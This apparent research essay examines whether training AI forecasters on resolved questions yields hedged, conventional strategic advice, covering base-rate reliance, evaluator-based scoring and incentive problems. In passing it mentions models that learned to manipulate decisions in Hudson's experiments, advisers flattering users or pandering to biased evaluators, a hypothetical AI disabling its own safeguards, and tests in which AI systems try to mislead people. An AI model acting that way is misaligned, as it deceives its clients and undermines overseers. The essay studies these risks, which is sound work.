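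Training on resolved questions doesn't reward this manipulation, because the outcomes are already fixed. Hudson suggests that it could still emerge if a model trained on historical data is later used where its forecasts can affect events. This record-optimizing habit would differ from hedging, because the adviser would favour predictable options instead of giving cautious probabilities. A government might then hear too little about promising policies whose results are hard to predict. So far this is theoretical, and no published experiment shows training on resolved questions producing it.

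### Would the habit appear in a written recommendation?

Forecasting habits could transfer to advice because training reinforces the reasoning a model writes before a forecast that scores well. If that reasoning usually starts with how often similar events happen, adjusts a little for the news and then checks expert opinion, the model may follow the same pattern when it advises a government on whether to require a test for AI systems. Its report might observe that few countries have required such a test, that serious incidents have been rare and that most experts expect voluntary testing to continue. All of this could be true and still lead to a poor recommendation to wait, if the government's inspectors had just seen an AI system disable its own safeguards. Ignoring evidence like that would tend to lower the model's score in training, but a written recommendation isn't scored, so the mistake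 wouldn't be corrected in the same way.

A sceptic can reply that training rewarded the model for weighing such evidence properly, so good judgement should carry over to strategic advice. In *AlphaBet*, training increased the average benefit the model got from reading articles. Training may help less in rare cases, but the sceptic can fairly answer that the untrained model may handle those even worse.

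The behaviour might also be limited to the forecasting format. A request for a policy report has no deadline or resolution criteria, and Chandak and colleagues found little transfer even from yes-or-no questions to short written answers, although better calibration did carry over to exams. But if the developer has one model produce the forecasts and another write the report, a hedge could reach the government without any transfer, because the second model would base its argument on the 8%.

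Later training might remove the habit. In Hudson's experiments, models that had learned to manipulate decisions stopped doing so after further training. They stopped sooner and more completely when two predictors competed on accuracy than when Hudson only removed the incentive to manipulate. The environments were small and artificial, so the results don't show that further training would do the same in a large language model. Later training can also add caution. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), which examines how language models respond to people seeking advice online, suggests that safety training based on human feedback may encourage hedging and validation.

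General models already tend to give conventional business advice. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked models to choose between opposing business strategies. The models mostly favoured making a product distinctive rather than similar to its competitors, using AI to assist workers rather than replace them, and planning for the long term rather than the short term. According to Levina (2026), this pattern held across thousands of simulations, almost regardless of the company's circumstances. Many of these recommendations may have been sensible, but nearly identical answers for very different companies suggest that the models made little use of the details.

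A trained forecaster that gives fashionable advice might therefore have done so before its training. Training on outcomes could even reduce this tendency if the questions covered business results and fashionable strategies failed as often as others, but it would do little if the questions were mostly about elections and sport.

The most practical objection is that base rates and expert opinion often improve advice. But suppose a government considers 100 precautions, each costing $10 million and preventing a possible loss of $100 million. The chance of loss is 5% in 90 cases and 25% in the other 10, so only those 10 precautions are worthwhile. An adviser who always gives the average, 7%, will never recommend a precaution. Compared with perfect advice, this costs the government an expected $150 million in total but adds only 0.0036 to the adviser's average Brier score.

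Suppose another adviser recognizes all 10 cases that justify the precaution but also raises false alarms. Each false alarm wastes an expected $5 million, so if there are more than 30, the government would do better with the adviser who always says 7%. So whether relying on base rates harms a client depends partly on how well the adviser would otherwise use the evidence.

### What advocates of AI advisers propose

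People who want AI systems to give strategic advice recognize that the advice is hard to check. Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, argues that existing technology could support AI systems that do strategic analysis, and that few people are working on this. He wants trust in these systems to rest on performance that people can verify. He suggests testing how well they forecast, play strategy games such as Civilization 5, and predict what particular experts would say about a strategic question after deliberating. He also suggests lighter checks, such as looking for contradictions and asking for detailed justification of unexpected claims.

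Some of these tests could encourage agreement with experts. An adviser scored on predicting experts' conclusions has no incentive to point out where the experts are wrong, though asking what the experts think after deliberation should remove some hasty mistakes. Surprising claims are more often false, so it is reasonable to ask for more justification of them. But if conventional recommendations got less scrutiny, the adviser would learn that they are easier to get accepted. A developer could reduce this problem by checking a sample of conventional recommendations just as carefully.

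Gooen may not see much harm in this, since he thinks conventional wisdom is often fairly good and leaves few opportunities for much better decisions. He also thinks that when leaders make serious mistakes, someone has often already recommended the right course and been ignored. If he is right, a hedging adviser would do most clients little harm. It would mainly harm the few for whom conventional wisdom is wrong, who would have the most to gain from independent advice.

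In *Project ideas*, Finnveden proposes finding methods of reasoning that work on questions with known answers, then applying them to questions whose answers are unknown. He argues that if AI systems keep answering unfamiliar questions correctly, that is evidence that they are reporting honestly and that their investigations lead towards the truth. He also thinks forecasts conditional on events people can influence would be especially helpful. The government could use them to compare its options, as long as the forecasts estimated the effects of its own actions.

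Forethought's 2024 essay develops this into a plan for long-term questions. Researchers would compare different kinds of argument on forecasts of one to 12 months to see which led to accurate results. They would state the lessons in understandable terms, such as how well arguments from analogy tend to work, and use them to guide human feedback on longer-term forecasts. They would also have some AI systems try to mislead people subtly, to see whether they noticed. According to the essay, future forecasters will probably use base rates as one flexible input, without a fixed step for producing them.

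This plan protects against record-optimizing habits better than a track record alone does, because researchers could examine the reasoning as well as the results. But a method chosen for its average accuracy might still rely too heavily on base rates, so researchers would need to compare methods on cases where strong evidence pointed away from the base rate. Even then, a method that predicts next month's events well might not help anyone judge a policy whose effects take a decade to appear.

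In the same essay's example, an AI trained to predict the stock market might develop excellent methods and interesting ideas about the world, while its developer sees only predicted prices. Similarly, an adviser could have learned a lot about AI safety and still give the government only a single probability. Getting that knowledge out would require ways to elicit and check explanations, which is a separate problem from rewarding accurate forecasts.

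In a later article, Forethought warns that training AI for conceptual work might reward answers that merely seem satisfying, and that an early tool could gain lasting trust before better ones exist. An adviser with a good record on familiar questions might gain that kind of trust on unfamiliar ones. Forethought adds that forecasts could start to affect the events they predict, though it expects this to become serious only once people trust AI forecasters very highly. For example, if enough legislators believed a forecast that the safety test had no chance of passing, they might stop supporting it.

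In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber says wide agreement among advisers could be a benefit. If people and governments had trustworthy advisers with shared methods of reasoning, he argues, they could recognize common dangers and coordinate a response. He also lists several doubts, including that advisers might flatter their users, that people might not be able to check whether the advice is wise, and that many groups would claim to have built truthful systems.

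Advisers that share methods could also make the same mistake. If ten governments faced the same choice about the safety test and their advisers all said 8%, none would require it, and each would take the other nine's agreement as confirmation. Advisers with different habits might persuade some governments to require the test, and the disagreement would prompt others to reconsider. Goldhaber's hope depends on the advisers agreeing because the evidence is strong, and governments would need some way to distinguish that from agreement caused by similar training.

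### Forecasting a future evaluator's verdict

In the discussion below his post, Gooen proposes a way to score strategies now, without waiting for their results. An AI system or a person recommends a strategy today. In ten years, or once a sufficiently capable AI exists, the most trusted AI evaluator then available rates the strategy on a numerical scale. Today's forecasting systems predict that rating, and people can use the predictions to compare strategies.

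This has an advantage over asking what experts think now, because the later evaluator may know more and reason better. A forecaster would be rewarded for correctly predicting that the evaluator will reject today's conventional wisdom. But the evaluator wouldn't see what would have happened under the strategies nobody tried. If the government decides against the safety test and no incident follows, an evaluator that judges by results might praise the decision, even though the evidence in 2026 supported a 25% risk. A careful evaluator would judge the decision by what the government could have known at the time. A forecaster trained on the ratings would learn to predict whichever approach the evaluator took.

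The developer would also have to wait ten years for the first ratings. It could start sooner by having today's best models rate strategies from a few years ago, but the forecaster might then learn what today's models rate highly rather than what the future evaluator would.

The format of the prediction can also affect the advice. Suppose an unconventional strategy has a 30% chance of a rating of 90 and a 70% chance of a rating of 20, while a conventional one is certain to get 50. A forecaster scored on squared error should predict the average, 41, for the unconventional strategy, so a government that picks the highest prediction will choose the conventional one. That may be right if the government has to commit to one strategy immediately. But if it could first run a cheap trial of the unconventional strategy and drop it if it failed, the 30% chance of a 90 would be very valuable. Asking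 the forecaster for the probability of each rating would preserve this information.

Training the adviser to write strategies with high predicted ratings would create a different problem. The adviser would gain by satisfying the evaluator's preferences, good or bad, whereas the forecaster can do well by describing them honestly. If the evaluator likes measured language and respectable sources, the adviser will learn to supply them. This would encourage conventional advice more directly than anything in an ordinary Brier reward would.

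Della Penna calculates the extent to which an adviser's influence over its evaluator could weaken its incentive to be honest. Suppose the reward ranges from 0 to 1, and the adviser's report can shift the probabilities of the evaluator's ratings by at most 5 percentage points. The advantage of honesty over other reports can then shrink by up to 0.10, half because the adviser can affect its own rating and half because it can pander to a biased evaluator. Larger rewards can outweigh an adviser's own interest in what the client decides, but they can't overcome its influence on the evaluator because they also increase the reward for pandering.

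Della Penna's remedy is to let the advice influence the client's decision but exclude it from the evidence used to rate the adviser. In the government's case, the evaluator might rely on inspection records and independent audits without reading the adviser's report. This would make it harder for an adviser to win a good rating through persuasion, but he says the quality of the evaluator remains a separate problem. An evaluator that simply prefers cautious policies could still reward an adviser for recommending them.
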